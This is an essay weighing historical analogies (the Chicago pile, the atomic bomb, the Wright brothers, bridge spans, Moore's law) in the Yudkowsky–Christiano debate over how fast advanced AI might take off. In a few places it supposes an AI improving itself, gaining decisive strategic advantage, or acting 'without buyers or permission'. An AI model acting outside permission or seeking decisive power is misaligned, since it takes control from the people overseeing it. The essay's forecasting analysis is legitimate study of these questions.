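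The arithmetic disproves any general rule that similar designs must have similar effects, but people may still see a threshold coming if they measure the right quantity. Even below the threshold, a pile multiplies stray neutrons. Each initial fission leads on average to a total of 1 ÷ (1 − k) fissions, which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Fermi's team measured the neutrons as the pile grew, which helped them predict the critical layer. Someone waiting for useful amounts of power would have seen no warning, which supports Yudkowsky's doubts about looking for precursors in economic output.

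The speed of a chain reaction's growth depends on both k and how long each generation lasts. In a pile that is only just critical, growth depends on a small share of neutrons that emerge after a delay, which gives operators time to control it. A bomb has a much higher k, and its generations last around a hundred-millionth of a second. Like the pile, an AI could cross the threshold and still improve slowly if each round of improvement required months of experiments or new computer chips.

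Christiano's main objection was that people are already improving AI. In the log of 20 and 21 September by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he expects AI to take over its own improvement at about the point where it makes progress as fast as humans do. AI output might double once a year for several years, then in six months once AI is doing the work, and then in three. If the doubling time kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first year after AI took over. That growth would be fast, but it would start from a pace that people had already set, whereas the Chicago pile had no comparable growth before it went critical. Christiano called Yudkowsky's threshold models "bonkers" and offered to bet against them. The physics of uranium can show what a threshold in AI research would look like, but not whether there is one.

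Grace wrote *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* largely to separate the pile's threshold from the 7,000-year jump in explosive power, because the two are easy to confuse. She notes that chemical explosives also use chain reactions, so chain reactions alone cannot explain why nuclear weapons were so much stronger. Physicists discovered fission only in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if bombs had grown steadily stronger over those years, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the old rate. The behaviour of a single pile therefore explains very little of the jump, which came mostly from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Grace sees no obvious equivalent of that gap in AI.

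This weakens the bomb as evidence for a fast takeoff. The pile illustrates a mechanism that might apply to AI, but its first run produced only about half a watt and had no immediate effect on the world. The bomb was a huge jump, but for a reason that probably does not apply to AI. It is a mistake to treat the size of the bomb's jump as evidence that the pile's mechanism will apply to AI, and the phrase "fission weapons" in Yudkowsky's list makes that mistake easy.

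### Christiano's outer limit

Christiano regarded nuclear weapons as "the outer limit of what looks plausible", meaning a case in which someone can spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive strategic advantage. He thought the atomic bomb was a more sudden jump than almost any other technology, and that Yudkowsky expected something much more extreme from AI.

His reason was that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars. With a few more years and a few tens of billions more, he said, the bomb would have become a significant improvement in destruction or deterrence per dollar, "but not totally insane". AI Impacts' research broadly supports his cost figure, with estimates of $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 dollars. About 90% of the money went on factories and on producing the uranium and plutonium. Grace puts the total at roughly 1% of American economic output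 in 1943, though spread over several years. A project this expensive is very different from a small team discovering a trick that everyone else has missed.

Christiano also thought it was no coincidence that the bomb came from a country that was outspending almost all the rest of the world on weapons, and that it took up a large part of that country's military resources. He later corrected both claims, saying that the United States accounted for only about 35% of world munitions spending, and the project for only a couple of per cent of the American total. Multiplying his two figures gives around 0.7% of world munitions spending.

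The correction considerably weakens his argument. The most important weapon of the war took a very small share of governments' weapons spending, which is close to the pattern Yudkowsky had described a week earlier. He argued that new technologies often begin as odd prototypes at the edge of a big field, where few people are investing, and gave "First atomic pile and bomb vs all Military R&D" as an example. On this view, the decisive AI system could come from a comparatively cheap project at the edge of the field, even if trillions of dollars went into AI generally.

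But the project was cheap only compared with a world war. Tens of billions of dollars is far more than a typical prototype costs, and only a few governments could have afforded it. Christiano can fairly point to the vast industrial effort the bomb required, and Yudkowsky to how little warning the size of the surrounding industry gave. Which point matters more for AI depends partly on whether the decisive system needs its own equivalent of the uranium factories. Christiano thought it would need a gigantic project. Yudkowsky said such a project would not shock him, though he would start to be surprised if spending on AGI exceeded the cost of a leading chip factory.

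### What the bomb did for its first owner

Yudkowsky himself suggested, as a challenge to Christiano's way of reasoning, that one could write off the atomic bomb as ordinary. He argued that large numbers of conventional weapons could have done most of what it did. The war against Japan supports this argument surprisingly well. On the night of 9 to 10 March 1945, nearly 300 American bombers attacked Tokyo with incendiaries, burned about 16 square miles of the city and killed about 100,000 people. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed fewer than 5 square miles, and estimates of the deaths it caused by the end of 1945 range from about 70,000 to 140,000.

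The main difference between atomic and conventional bombing was the number of aircraft required. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official study of the air war, estimated in 1946 that it would have taken about 220 bombers with conventional loads to do the same damage to Hiroshima. An air force with hundreds of bombers could already destroy a city in a night, so the bomb added less to what the United States could do in August 1945 than the figure of 4,500 suggests, though it added much more to what one aeroplane could do.

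The bomb's effect on the Japanese surrender is harder to establish. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. But the Soviet Union had declared war on Japan on 8 August, and Japan was already short of food and fuel under blockade. The Survey concluded that Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945 without either the atomic bombs or the Soviet declaration. Later historians have questioned whether its evidence supports such a confident claim, and they still disagree about how much each event contributed to the surrender. The bombs killed enormous numbers of people at once, so the answer to the question about immediate effects on the world is also yes.

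Yudkowsky also said that Japan had been bluffed into believing the United States could drop a nuclear bomb every week. He was right that there was no stockpile, but "bluffed" overstates the case. On 10 August, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, reported that another bomb should be ready to use after 17 or 18 August, and the army expected several more in the following months.

Production slowed after the war. According to a count that AI Impacts takes second-hand from Chuck Hansen's history *Swords of Armageddon*, the United States had built nine bombs and exploded five by the end of the Bikini tests in 1946, which left four. With four Nagasaki-type bombs it could have done terrible damage to the Soviet Union, but there is little reason to think it could have defeated the Soviet army, which then occupied much of eastern Europe. The stockpile grew over the next few years,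 but the American monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949.

The United States was therefore the only country with the weapon for four years, yet it did not have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to overcome all opposition. One could object that it never really tried, and that a more ruthless government with a few hundred bombs might have succeeded. That possibility is a good reason not to dismiss the danger of a short technological lead, but the case is not a historical precedent for such a lead giving a country decisive power.

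Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on AGI resembling nuclear weapons. He told Christiano that he expected AGI to be different from earlier technologies, and that if it were just like nuclear weapons, he would not be so much more worried about it than about them. An atomic bomb cannot design a better bomb or build the factory for the next one, and his fears depended on an AI that could do the equivalent. Christiano accepted that this position was coherent but complained that it led to no predictions about AI that anyone could check in the short term.

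## Powered flight: which moment resembles advanced AI

Both sides in the dialogues used the aeroplane as an analogy. On 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, Orville and Wilbur Wright made the first controlled flights in a powered aeroplane. Yudkowsky thought the arrival of AGI would resemble that day. Christiano thought AI had already had its equivalent of 1903, and that the years ahead would resemble the decades in which engineers turned a fragile prototype into a means of transport. The history of flight fits Christiano's account of how slowly aeroplanes came to matter and Yudkowsky's account of who made the breakthrough.

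### Two readings of the first flight

Commenting on Christiano's essay at the start of their log (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky granted that the Wrights had built prototypes before the 1903 Flyer, "but they weren't prototypes that flew but 80% slower". Later that month, in a log with Christiano and Cotra, he added that the Flyer did not need unprecedented materials to do something unprecedented, and that nobody could have predicted it by studying the vehicles of the day. He expected AGI to arrive in the same way. It would simply happen one day, and people would fit it into a story about AI progress only afterwards. Wilbur Wright's own forecast is good evidence for the point about prediction, since he later admitted telling Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years.

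Cotra explained Christiano's reading in the same log. She expected a lag between a first prototype and any large effect. On this view, the Kitty Hawk moment had already happened for the kind of AI that could transform the world or kill everyone, and like the original, it did not have a huge effect immediately. Her example was AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and convinced many researchers that such networks were worth pursuing. However, AI Impacts found that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the trend in error rates.

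In a follow-up log by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, traced the two analogies to the dispute over whether AGI mainly needs more scaling or still needs large new insights. So each man chose his analogy because of what he already believed about AI, and the history of aeroplanes can't settle whose belief was right. But it can be used to test two assumptions behind Christiano's reading: that the first working version of a technology has little effect, and that a small team gets far ahead only where little is at stake.

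Bensinger doubted that the first assumption holds in general. He argued that a prototype's quality depends mostly on the physics of the technology, and he could not see what would make every first version weak. The first atomic bombs destroyed cities, which supports his view, but the aeroplane is a much better example for Christiano.

### From gliders to airliners

Flight has a real threshold, because an aeroplane stays on the ground until its wings produce enough lift. At a given angle, lift grows with the square of the wing's speed through the air. A wing moving at 80% of the speed it needs produces only 64% of the necessary lift, and a wing moving at 20% of that speed produces 4%. Yudkowsky was right that nobody could have built a Flyer that flew at a fifth of the speed, and that a machine can be most of the way to flying without flying.

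But the Wrights already had gliders, which could do part of what a powered airplane does. A glider gives up height to keep its speed, so it can fly without an engine. In the autumn of 1902 Wilbur glided 622 feet in 26 seconds. The first powered flight, fourteen months later, covered 120 feet in 12 seconds. Only the fourth and last flight that day, which covered 852 feet in 59 seconds, went farther than the best glide.

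*If a technology may introduce catastrophic risks, how do you develop it?* recounts that the death of the glider pilot Otto Lilienthal moved the Wright brothers to take up the problem of flight, and that they wanted to avoid his fate. They decided that the main difficulty was control, so they experimented with gliders for years before adding a motor, sometimes standing on the ground and flying a glider like a kite. Wilbur wrote that once a machine was under proper control, "the motor problem will be quickly solved". He was right, and their mechanic built the engine in about six weeks. A visitor to their camp in 1902 could have seen that they were close, much as Fermi's team could see its pile approaching the critical point, but someone watching only for a powered machine to lift a person would have seen no progress until the day it happened.

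Aeroplanes took much longer to affect anyone else:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1896 | Lilienthal dies after a glider crash |
| 1900–1902 | The Wrights test three gliders near Kitty Hawk |
| 1901 | They build a wind tunnel and measure the lift of small model wings |
| 1903 | They make four powered flights in one day |
| 1905 | Wilbur stays up for 39 minutes and covers about 24 miles |
| 1909 | The US Army buys its first aeroplane, from the Wrights |
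| 1911 | Italian airmen scout and drop bombs in Libya |
| 1914–1918 | The warring countries build aeroplanes by the tens of thousands |
| 1919 | John Alcock and Arthur Brown fly the Atlantic non-stop, and a daily passenger service opens between London and Paris |
| 1939 | Pan American starts regular passenger flights across the Atlantic |
| Late 1950s | More passengers cross the Atlantic by air than by sea |

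The Wrights' flights of 1903 had almost no immediate effect on the world. Their first military sale came almost six years later, and it took half a century for aeroplanes to carry more passengers across the Atlantic than ships did. Much of the progress in between came from a war in which governments paid for aeroplanes whether or not they were profitable.

The Wrights also gained no lasting power. They did not fly from October 1905 until May 1908, partly to hide their design from competitors while they looked for buyers. When Wilbur demonstrated the machine in France in August 1908, he astonished the French pilots by flying much better than they could. Less than a year later, Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in an aeroplane of his own. The Wrights' lead of several years over everyone else brought them a good income and a long series of patent lawsuits.

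### What the flight records show

AI Impacts' series of airspeed records begins with the first flight, so it has no earlier trend to compare that flight with. The Flyer would have set no records in an older series for altitude or speed. It flew about ten feet above the sand, and a balloon had reached 4,000 metres in 1784. Its airspeed was around 30 miles per hour, and an electric railcar in Germany had reached 130 two months earlier. The only jump in 1903 was that powered flight went from impossible to barely possible. AI Impacts' counts therefore leave out the event Yudkowsky cited, and their low totals are no evidence against him on this point. Christiano could reply that hardly anyone was paying for powered flight in 1903, so the jump had little value at the time.

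AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers official records from 1903 to 1976. Only one aircraft in it is more than ten years ahead of the trend, the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet that broke the record in 1956. According to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*, Britain had been far behind in supersonic design in the late 1940s, and the government asked for a research aircraft to help it catch up. MiGFlug's *The British Jet That Flew Faster Than the Sun* (2026) gives the new record as 1,132 miles per hour and the old one as 822. The record had been rising by 16 miles per hour each year, so the gain of 310 represents about 19 years of progress, although the new record was only 38% higher than the old one.

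The rules for records also make the jump look more sudden than it was, because they count only aircraft that can take off under their own power. American test pilots had already flown faster in rocket planes dropped from bombers in flight, and one such plane reached about 1,600 miles per hour in 1953. Anyone who followed those flights could have expected the official record to rise sharply soon. After the jump, the record continued to rise quickly, by an average of 129 miles per hour a year until 1965.

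The jet engine is a better test of Christiano's view. It was a fundamentally new way to drive an aeroplane, and it arrived in an industry where several governments were spending heavily on speed. A German piston-engined aeroplane set the last official speed record before the Second World War, 469 miles per hour, in 1939. A British jet raised it to 606 in November 1945. At the earlier pace, a gain of that size would have taken around ten years, and more than six had passed, so the jet put the record only a few years ahead of the earlier trend. Engineers had already worked so hard on piston-engined aeroplanes that the first jets were not vastly faster than the best piston-engined fighters. Christiano expected new ideas in AI to follow much the same pattern.

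Aeroplanes did cause a large jump in a different series, the speed of passengers across the Atlantic. When Alcock and Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in 1919, in a modified bomber from the First World War, they averaged 106 knots. The fastest liner had managed about 26. AI Impacts found smaller jumps in the same series for later aircraft:

| Year | Aircraft | Speed in knots | Years ahead of trend |
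|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | Modified Vickers Vimy bomber | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 |
| 1973 | Concorde | 1,035 | 19 |
| 1974 | SR-71 | 1,569 | 21 |

The Atlantic record jumped in 1919 because a fast aeroplane had the range to cross the ocean, not because aeroplanes had suddenly become faster. A French racing aeroplane had flown at about 110 knots in 1913, slightly faster than the bomber's average, but it could not have stayed in the air long enough to make the crossing. The jump with the first intercontinental missile also came when a fast vehicle gained enough range.

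AI Impacts saw this history as weak support for the idea that jumps happen where people pay less attention. The steamship companies competed openly for the fastest crossing, and from 1841 to 1909 the record rose in small steps. Later aviators seem to have cared less about the record. For example, the crew that made the fastest crossing by a subsonic airliner, in 1979, used a 1965 aircraft and apparently decided to try for the record shortly beforehand.

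The jump of 1919 does not fit this pattern very well. Shipping companies had spent decades and large sums trying to make Atlantic crossings faster, and the *Daily Mail* had been offering £10,000 for a non-stop flight since 1913. The winners then crossed four times as fast as the best liner, using a technology that the shipping companies had not developed. But their bomber carried two people and a small bag of mail, while a liner carried more than two thousand passengers. Christiano does expect smooth progress in the cost of travelling a mile, and the 1919 flight did not improve on that. Companies had another twenty years to invest in aeroplanes before regular transatlantic passenger flights began.

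### Crowded fields and secrets

The Wrights ran a bicycle shop in Ohio, and Christiano needed to explain how two such people could get years ahead of everyone else. In the follow-up log by Christiano and colleagues, he gave two beliefs that together account for it:

- Making something valuable generally takes a lot of work. He considered this a strong regularity in the history of technology. The more people have already searched an area, the more work it takes to do much better than they did.
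- Larger returns attract more people. He was slightly less confident of this one, which he called a fact about sociology.

Either belief is a reason to doubt that a small team will suddenly make something enormously valuable. A small team cannot do a vast amount of work, and if the work is small, the large reward should already have attracted other people, one of whom would probably have done it first. A small team can still get far ahead where the reward is small, because it has few competitors.

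The Wrights fit this account if their invention was worth little when they made it. In the log by Christiano and colleagues from 20 and 21 September, Christiano says that the Flyer had to improve a lot before it mattered, that flying became more like an industry as it improved, and that this is closely related to why so few people were working on it. He expected AI to be what this reference calls a crowded field, in which many well-funded groups already pursue the same improvement. He told Yudkowsky that individual projects in such a field will often go from failing to working when someone learns a trick, but that the leading projects will rarely gain much from one because they have already made the easy improvements.

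He also said he would be surprised, roughly speaking, by research whose results were worth far more than it cost. A tenfold return would not surprise him if someone had picked the case for its success. The Wrights spent a little under $1,000 on their experiments through 1903, and in 1909 the US Army paid them $30,000 for one aeroplane. That return is more than tenfold, but the comparison leaves out the brothers' own labour, five more years of development, and all the inventors who spent money on flight and got nothing.

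Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work but did not think this was enough to support Christiano's conclusion. An advance might take 20 or even 200 people, and he thought core research teams often stop benefiting from extra people at around 50. To rule out a sudden leap, Christiano also had to assume that AGI would cost something like $100 billion, that several groups would spend $10 billion first, and that $10 billion would buy much of the benefit.

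His main reply was that investors often put their money in the wrong place. He compared the Flyer with all spending at the time on machines for travel, as he had compared the atomic bomb with military research. Nearly all of that money went to railways, ships and motor vehicles, and it did not make a railway company any more likely to invent the aeroplane.

Yudkowsky connected this with the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a secret, an important truth that people can discover but few know. Thiel thinks innovation has slowed partly because people no longer believe such truths remain to be found. Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's view requires a world without secrets, at least about AGI. In that world, nobody could spend $1 billion on the right approach before somebody else spent $100 million on it, because everyone would already know which approach was right and how much it would earn. He compared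 it to a world in which investors had foreseen the value of a fast vaccine and had factories waiting when Covid-19 appeared. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy was more sceptical about secrets, because so few start-ups with plausible plans to transform an industry succeed.

Yudkowsky could imagine AGI coming from an industry where dozens of companies already competed, as in chipmaking, rather than depending on a secret. But he objected to treating that as the default. He also pointed out that even in chipmaking, where competitors invest billions, TSMC had a real lead, as Intel had before it.

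Bensinger tried to use the Wrights to explain how Yudkowsky and Christiano differed. He suggested that on Yudkowsky's view, the Wrights knew a secret. On Christiano's view, plenty of people could see that someone might build an aeroplane, and the Wrights just cared about it more. Or perhaps they did know engineering secrets, but only because other people had correctly judged those secrets to be worth little money and had not bothered to learn them. Yudkowsky similarly thought Christiano would allow for a secret only because the industry was tiny and the invention itself was nearly worthless.

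The history suggests that the Wrights had a real secret. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, was building a piloted aeroplane at the same time, with $50,000 from the War Department and about $20,000 from the Smithsonian. His engine was about four times as powerful as theirs, but his machine was structurally weak and gave the pilot little control. It fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights succeeded. So at least one government was willing to pay for a flying machine, but it backed a man who had concentrated on the engine. The Wrights had roughly a seventieth of his money, but they understood control and had better measurements of lift. Langley's funding is an example of what Yudkowsky meant by money that misses the key path.

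Even so, Langley's budget was tiny compared with what the railways spent. Christiano's rule gives different answers depending on whether the field is powered flight, which had only a handful of inventors in 1903, or transport as a whole, which was extremely crowded. This is a serious difficulty for him, because after any surprise someone can say that the winner was working in a neglected field, and the rule then excludes no outcome. To make a prediction with it, one has to define the field in advance.

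Christiano doubted that some separate technology would help with general problem solving but not with the things people already do with machine learning, because he thought it was "all the same stuff". He also expected spending to grow until skilled people, rather than money, became the main limit. If he was right, a team that found a much better method would be competing with an entire industry that wanted the same thing. But if most of the industry is not looking where the crucial method is, the Wrights are a fair precedent for a small team finding it first.

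Christiano admitted that a newcomer can also overtake a field by improving faster than everyone else. But he expected people to start using the new approach while it was still slightly worse than the old one. The history of transatlantic travel supports him. For decades, aeroplanes were worse than ships at carrying passengers across the Atlantic, and airlines and governments invested heavily in them long before they took most of the traffic.

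### How long the lag has to be

The aeroplane is good evidence that years can pass between an invention and its effects on the world. Both sides accepted that such lags exist, and Yudkowsky thought they made a surprise more likely. He expected AGI to begin as a research prototype much more advanced than anything on sale, because turning prototypes into products takes so long. On this reasoning, a longer lag means less warning from the economy about what laboratories can already do. Christiano thought the lag would shrink in stages. He reasoned that current AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast, so systems in between should take an intermediate time.

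We cannot infer from the aeroplane how short the lag could become, because so much of the delay was physical. Manufacturers had to build better engines and stronger airframes, every additional aeroplane took money and factory time, and people had to train pilots and build airfields. A company that has trained an AI model can copy it in minutes and run as many copies as its computers allow, which removes much of the delay in manufacturing and in training operators. It would still take time to make the system reliable, find good uses for it, and obtain more chips and permission to use it. These steps could take years, but nothing in the history of flight implies that they must take decades.

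The lag also matters less if, as Yudkowsky feared, an AI can act without buyers or permission. Aeroplanes affected the world only as armies and airlines bought and flew them, so their influence could grow no faster than people were willing to pay for it.

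## Bridges and computer chips: what steady progress shows

In the dialogues, "bridges" came to stand for ordinary technologies that improve bit by bit. Shah said that if he had to justify his default expectation of continuity, he would point to facts about bridges, buildings and materials. Yudkowsky, who denied that bridges have anything to do with AI, imagined the gradualists asking him to produce "some really large bridges". But the gradualists' favourite survey, by AI Impacts, found eight discontinuities of more than ten years in the record for the longest bridge span, four of them of more than a hundred years. Computer chips are a much better example of steady progress, though even their smooth curve was of little use for predicting what people would notice about their computers.

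### The longest bridge spans

A span is the stretch of a bridge between two neighbouring supports, so a very long bridge on many piers may have only short spans. These are the eight jumps:

| Bridge | Year | Span in feet | Years ahead of trend | Holds up under other trend lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakzam, Tibet | 1430 | 449 | 2,230 | Yes |
| Menai, Wales | 1826 | 577 | 146 | No |
| Great Suspension Bridge, Switzerland | 1834 | 889 | 403 | Yes |
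| Wheeling, United States | 1849 | 1,010 | 70 | No |
| Niagara Clifton, United States and Canada | 1869 | 1,260 | 14 | Yes |
| George Washington, New York | 1931 | 3,501 | 132 | Yes |
| Golden Gate, San Francisco | 1937 | 4,200 | 19 | No |
| Akashi Kaikyo, Japan | 1998 | 6,532 | 56 | Yes |

AI Impacts informally tried different straight lines as the past trend, and five of the jumps depended less on the choice of line than the rest did. Chakzam is the largest of the five. But Grace also asked whether the earlier records formed a clear trend, and the George Washington Bridge is the only bridge on her list of ten large, robust events. Her caution about the older bridges seems right. Before 1826 the record grew by an average of only 0.25 feet a year, according to AI Impacts, so a bridge 25 feet longer than the last one would count as a century of progress.

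When the George Washington Bridge opened between New York and New Jersey in 1931, its span was 1,651 feet longer than the previous record, the 1,850-foot span of the Ambassador Bridge in Detroit. The record had grown by about 12 feet a year since the Menai Bridge of 1826, so a gain of 1,651 feet would have taken about 134 years at that rate. It came two years after the Ambassador Bridge opened, which put it about 132 years ahead of the trend, the figure given in the table.

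As with the *Great Eastern*, the result depends on the assumed curve. If the record grew by a steady percentage between the same two dates, the rate was about 1.1% a year, and the new bridge was only about 54 years ahead. AI Impacts warns that the history of spans is close to neither a straight line nor an exponential, so neither figure is clearly right.

As a ratio, the jump is much less impressive. *George Washington Bridge*, a page from the American Society of Civil Engineers, describes the span as "virtually double" that of its largest predecessor. Structure magazine's *Othmar Ammann's George Washington Bridge, NYC* describes it as more than twice as long as any earlier suspension bridge, which was true when Ammann designed it in 1924 but not when it opened.

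One large jump makes the next one look smaller, because the formula divides by the average rate of past progress. The Golden Gate Bridge added another 699 feet six years after the George Washington Bridge, yet it counts as only 19 years ahead. The George Washington Bridge had more than doubled the average rate. At the old rate of 12 feet a year, the Golden Gate would have been about 50 years ahead.

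### Why records jump when someone builds big

The Hudson is wide at 179th Street, and the US War Department approved a design for the George Washington Bridge with both towers close to the shores, which required a span of about 3,500 feet. A 2,600-foot span would have been a natural next step in the record for longest span, but it would have been too short. The bridge also needed someone to commission it. Suburbs and car ownership were growing, and the Port of New York Authority, a public body established in 1921, was looking for bridges to build.

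Engineers had long considered such a span possible. Gustav Lindenthal, Ammann's former employer, had been proposing a Hudson bridge with a span of around 3,000 feet since the 1880s, but he never raised the money. Ammann improved the design, and according to ASCE his system of stiffening trusses saved nearly $10 million. Even so, the date of the jump depended heavily on when someone agreed to pay for the bridge.

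The tallest buildings show a similar pattern. AI Impacts found that the Singer Building of 1908 and the Metropolitan Life Tower of 1909, both in New York, were more than 300 years ahead of the trend in building height. Each was the headquarters of a company that wanted a very tall tower. One such customer can break a record but hardly changes an average. If a country builds a thousand bridges with spans of 100 feet and then one of 3,500 feet, its record rises 35-fold, while its average span rises by about 3 feet.

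This explanation helps the gradualists. They expect smooth progress in things that many people are trying to improve, and few drivers care about the length of a span. The bridge that opened in 1931 gave New Yorkers another way across a river they could already cross by ferry or, since 1927, through the Holland Tunnel. It was useful, but it had no sudden effect on the world and gave nobody a decisive advantage. Still, anyone who cites bridges as evidence of continuity should say which measure they mean, because span length, the obvious one, has jumped many times.

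### How chip-makers kept to the curve

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical computer chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years, and the prediction became known as Moore's law. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work. Apple's M1 chip of 2020 had 16 billion. That is almost 23 doublings in 49 years, or one every 2.2 years.

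Shulman gave a general explanation of such curves in the log of late September by Christiano and colleagues. Thousands or millions of people contribute to technology, and he thought that past ideas had not been so "concentrated and lumpy" that the law of large numbers fails as a first approximation. Suppose that a year's progress is the sum of *n* independent improvements, and that the size of each typically varies by as much as its own average. The total then varies by a fraction of 1 ÷ √*n*:

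| Improvements in a year | Typical variation in the year's progress |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% |

The result is smooth even though each improvement is unpredictable. But the argument assumes that no single improvement is comparable in size to all the others combined. If one were, the total would be unpredictable despite the thousands of small ones. Shulman believed that the history of technology, including computer science, justifies this assumption. Chip-makers also kept to the curve partly through planning, and for years they published shared roadmaps of what each generation of chips would need.

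The smooth curve also required more and more work. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so it is a measure of effort rather than a headcount. Their reasoning uses a simple identity:

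rate of progress = progress per researcher × number of researchers

If the rate of progress stays the same while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, each researcher must be contributing about an eighteenth as much. Research effort had to grow by about 7% a year over the roughly four decades in the data. So we can't infer from Moore's law what a fixed number of researchers would have achieved, because companies kept hiring.

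In his logged discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano similarly distinguished progress over time from progress relative to effort. He expected AI's performance to depend smoothly on research spending. If a large laboratory takes over a problem from a lone programmer, performance can rise sharply within a year and still be no higher than one would expect from the extra spending.

### Christiano's case from large industries

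In his follow-up log with colleagues, Christiano named machine learning and semiconductors as big industries where his rule that large gains take a lot of work holds especially strongly. Yudkowsky partly agreed, telling him that it is "legitimately hard" to produce a chip with 50% better transistors before TSMC does. TSMC is the Taiwanese company that makes many of the most advanced chips.

Christiano also argued that most years are boring in most technologies. Batteries, solar panels, robots and microscopes get somewhat better without astonishing anyone. He concluded that Yudkowsky must also expect boring years by default, or he would be getting "hammered" by reality every time. He suggested that their real disagreement must therefore be about why AGI is different. Yudkowsky said that most of this seemed right and that, to him, natural selection, humans and AGI obviously belonged together.

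Boring years are weaker evidence for Christiano than they seem, however, because a forecaster can be right nearly every year and still miss most of the progress. Only seven years between 1826 and 1998 brought a notable jump in bridge spans, so someone who always predicted a boring year would have been right about 96% of the time. But three bridges, the George Washington, the Golden Gate and the Akashi Kaikyo, account for about 70% of the 5,955 feet by which the record grew over that period. Chips are better evidence for Christiano because their progress was spread much more evenly over the years.

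The comparison between AI and the chip industry was partly a forecast about how the AI industry would grow. Christiano guessed in 2021 that the world spent around $100 billion a year on hardware research and $10 billion on AI research. He expected AI spending to reach something like trillions before the most dangerous systems arrived, which would make AI a crowded field. Yudkowsky asked whether his prediction would change if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano replied that he would simply have been wrong if this meant something as extreme as an AI building structures around the sun.

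The two men also discussed whether one company could get far ahead in chips. Yudkowsky pointed to TPUs, which Google designs for neural networks, as a significant jump over GPUs, the graphics chips that most AI developers used. Christiano thought TPUs were about as good as GPUs or slightly worse, and looked attractive because Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, charged a tenfold markup. Yudkowsky said such a markup sounded "pretty un-Paul-ish". Christiano replied that Nvidia's lead had not been worth much until recently, because the company had sold few GPUs for anything but games. He predicted that competitors would erode the markup.

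That prediction did badly over the next few years. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, rose from about 65% in the financial year ending in January 2022 to about 75% three years later, while demand for AI chips soared. Christiano had already admitted that he had overestimated how aggressively Google would compete with Nvidia. This suggests that one company can keep a valuable lead in a crowded field for longer than he expected, but it does not show a sudden leap in the chips themselves. Shulman's expectation in the follow-up log fits better. He thought the data on technology markets point to a few leading firms, often with one clearly dominant, whose technology is months to a few years ahead.

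### Yudkowsky's objections to the graphs

Moore's law came up on 22 September 2021, in the log published as *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. Shulman had supported the gradualists by citing "quite continuous hardware progress" and software progress that rarely made ten years of gains in one year. Yudkowsky replied that people can redraw their graphs afterwards so that some version of Moore's law continues. He said that in 2000 everyone was impressed that processors ran at higher speeds every year and computers became noticeably faster, and that this version did not continue.

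He was referring to clock speeds, the number of steps a processor takes each second. In 1990 the fastest processors for home computers ran at about 33 million steps a second, and by the end of 2000 they ran at 1.5 billion. They reached 3.8 billion in 2004 but only about 5.3 billion in 2020, while the number of transistors per chip kept doubling.

The two trends separated because of heat. As long as engineers could lower the voltage whenever they shrank a transistor, smaller transistors could switch faster without making a chip hotter, a relationship called Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to its capacitance, times the square of its voltage, times its clock speed. Shrinking every dimension to 0.7 of its size also reduced the capacitance and voltage to 0.7, and let the clock run about 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor fell to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about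 half. Each transistor's area also halved, so power per unit of area stayed about the same. In the mid-2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because the transistors leaked too much current, so higher clock speeds meant more heat.

A reader of the log objected that nobody had redefined Moore's law, since Moore's original 1965 graphs did not include clock speed. The reader blamed much of the stagnation of home computers in the 2010s on Intel, which had fallen behind in manufacturing and had little competition. Chips for phones and graphics, many of them made by TSMC, kept improving rapidly.

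The reader is right about Moore's graphs, and Yudkowsky's claim that home computers did not get a lot faster between 2010 and 2020 leaves out what graphics chips could do. But Yudkowsky's main point still holds, because someone in 2000 who expected clock speeds to keep rising with transistor counts would have been wrong about the speeds, even though the counts did keep rising. He thought the graphs of AI progress might fail in the same way, and said he would not be terribly surprised if GPT-4, the expected successor to GPT-3, did as well on benchmarks as the trend predicted without seeming much smarter in conversation.

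Shulman answered that people's judgements of how sensible language models sound had so far correlated well with the benchmarks. He also agreed that trends change and become less trustworthy the further ahead we look. The relevant trend in AI had held while the inputs grew by a factor of 100 million to a billion, so he was pretty confident it would hold for the next factor of a hundred, but not for a factor of ten billion.

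In the late September log by Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky raised another possibility, the kind of argument made by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in which a graph stays on track because technologies "hop new modes as needed". Kurzweil's best-known graph shows the computing power that a fixed sum of money could buy over the twentieth century. It rises fairly steadily as engineers move from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and finally chips. Yudkowsky asked how Christiano's view differed from this one, and whether it really ruled out a single idea making computing power four times as effective. A smooth curve evidently does not rule this out, since Kurzweil's curve continued steadily through the arrival of the transistor, one of the great inventions of the century.

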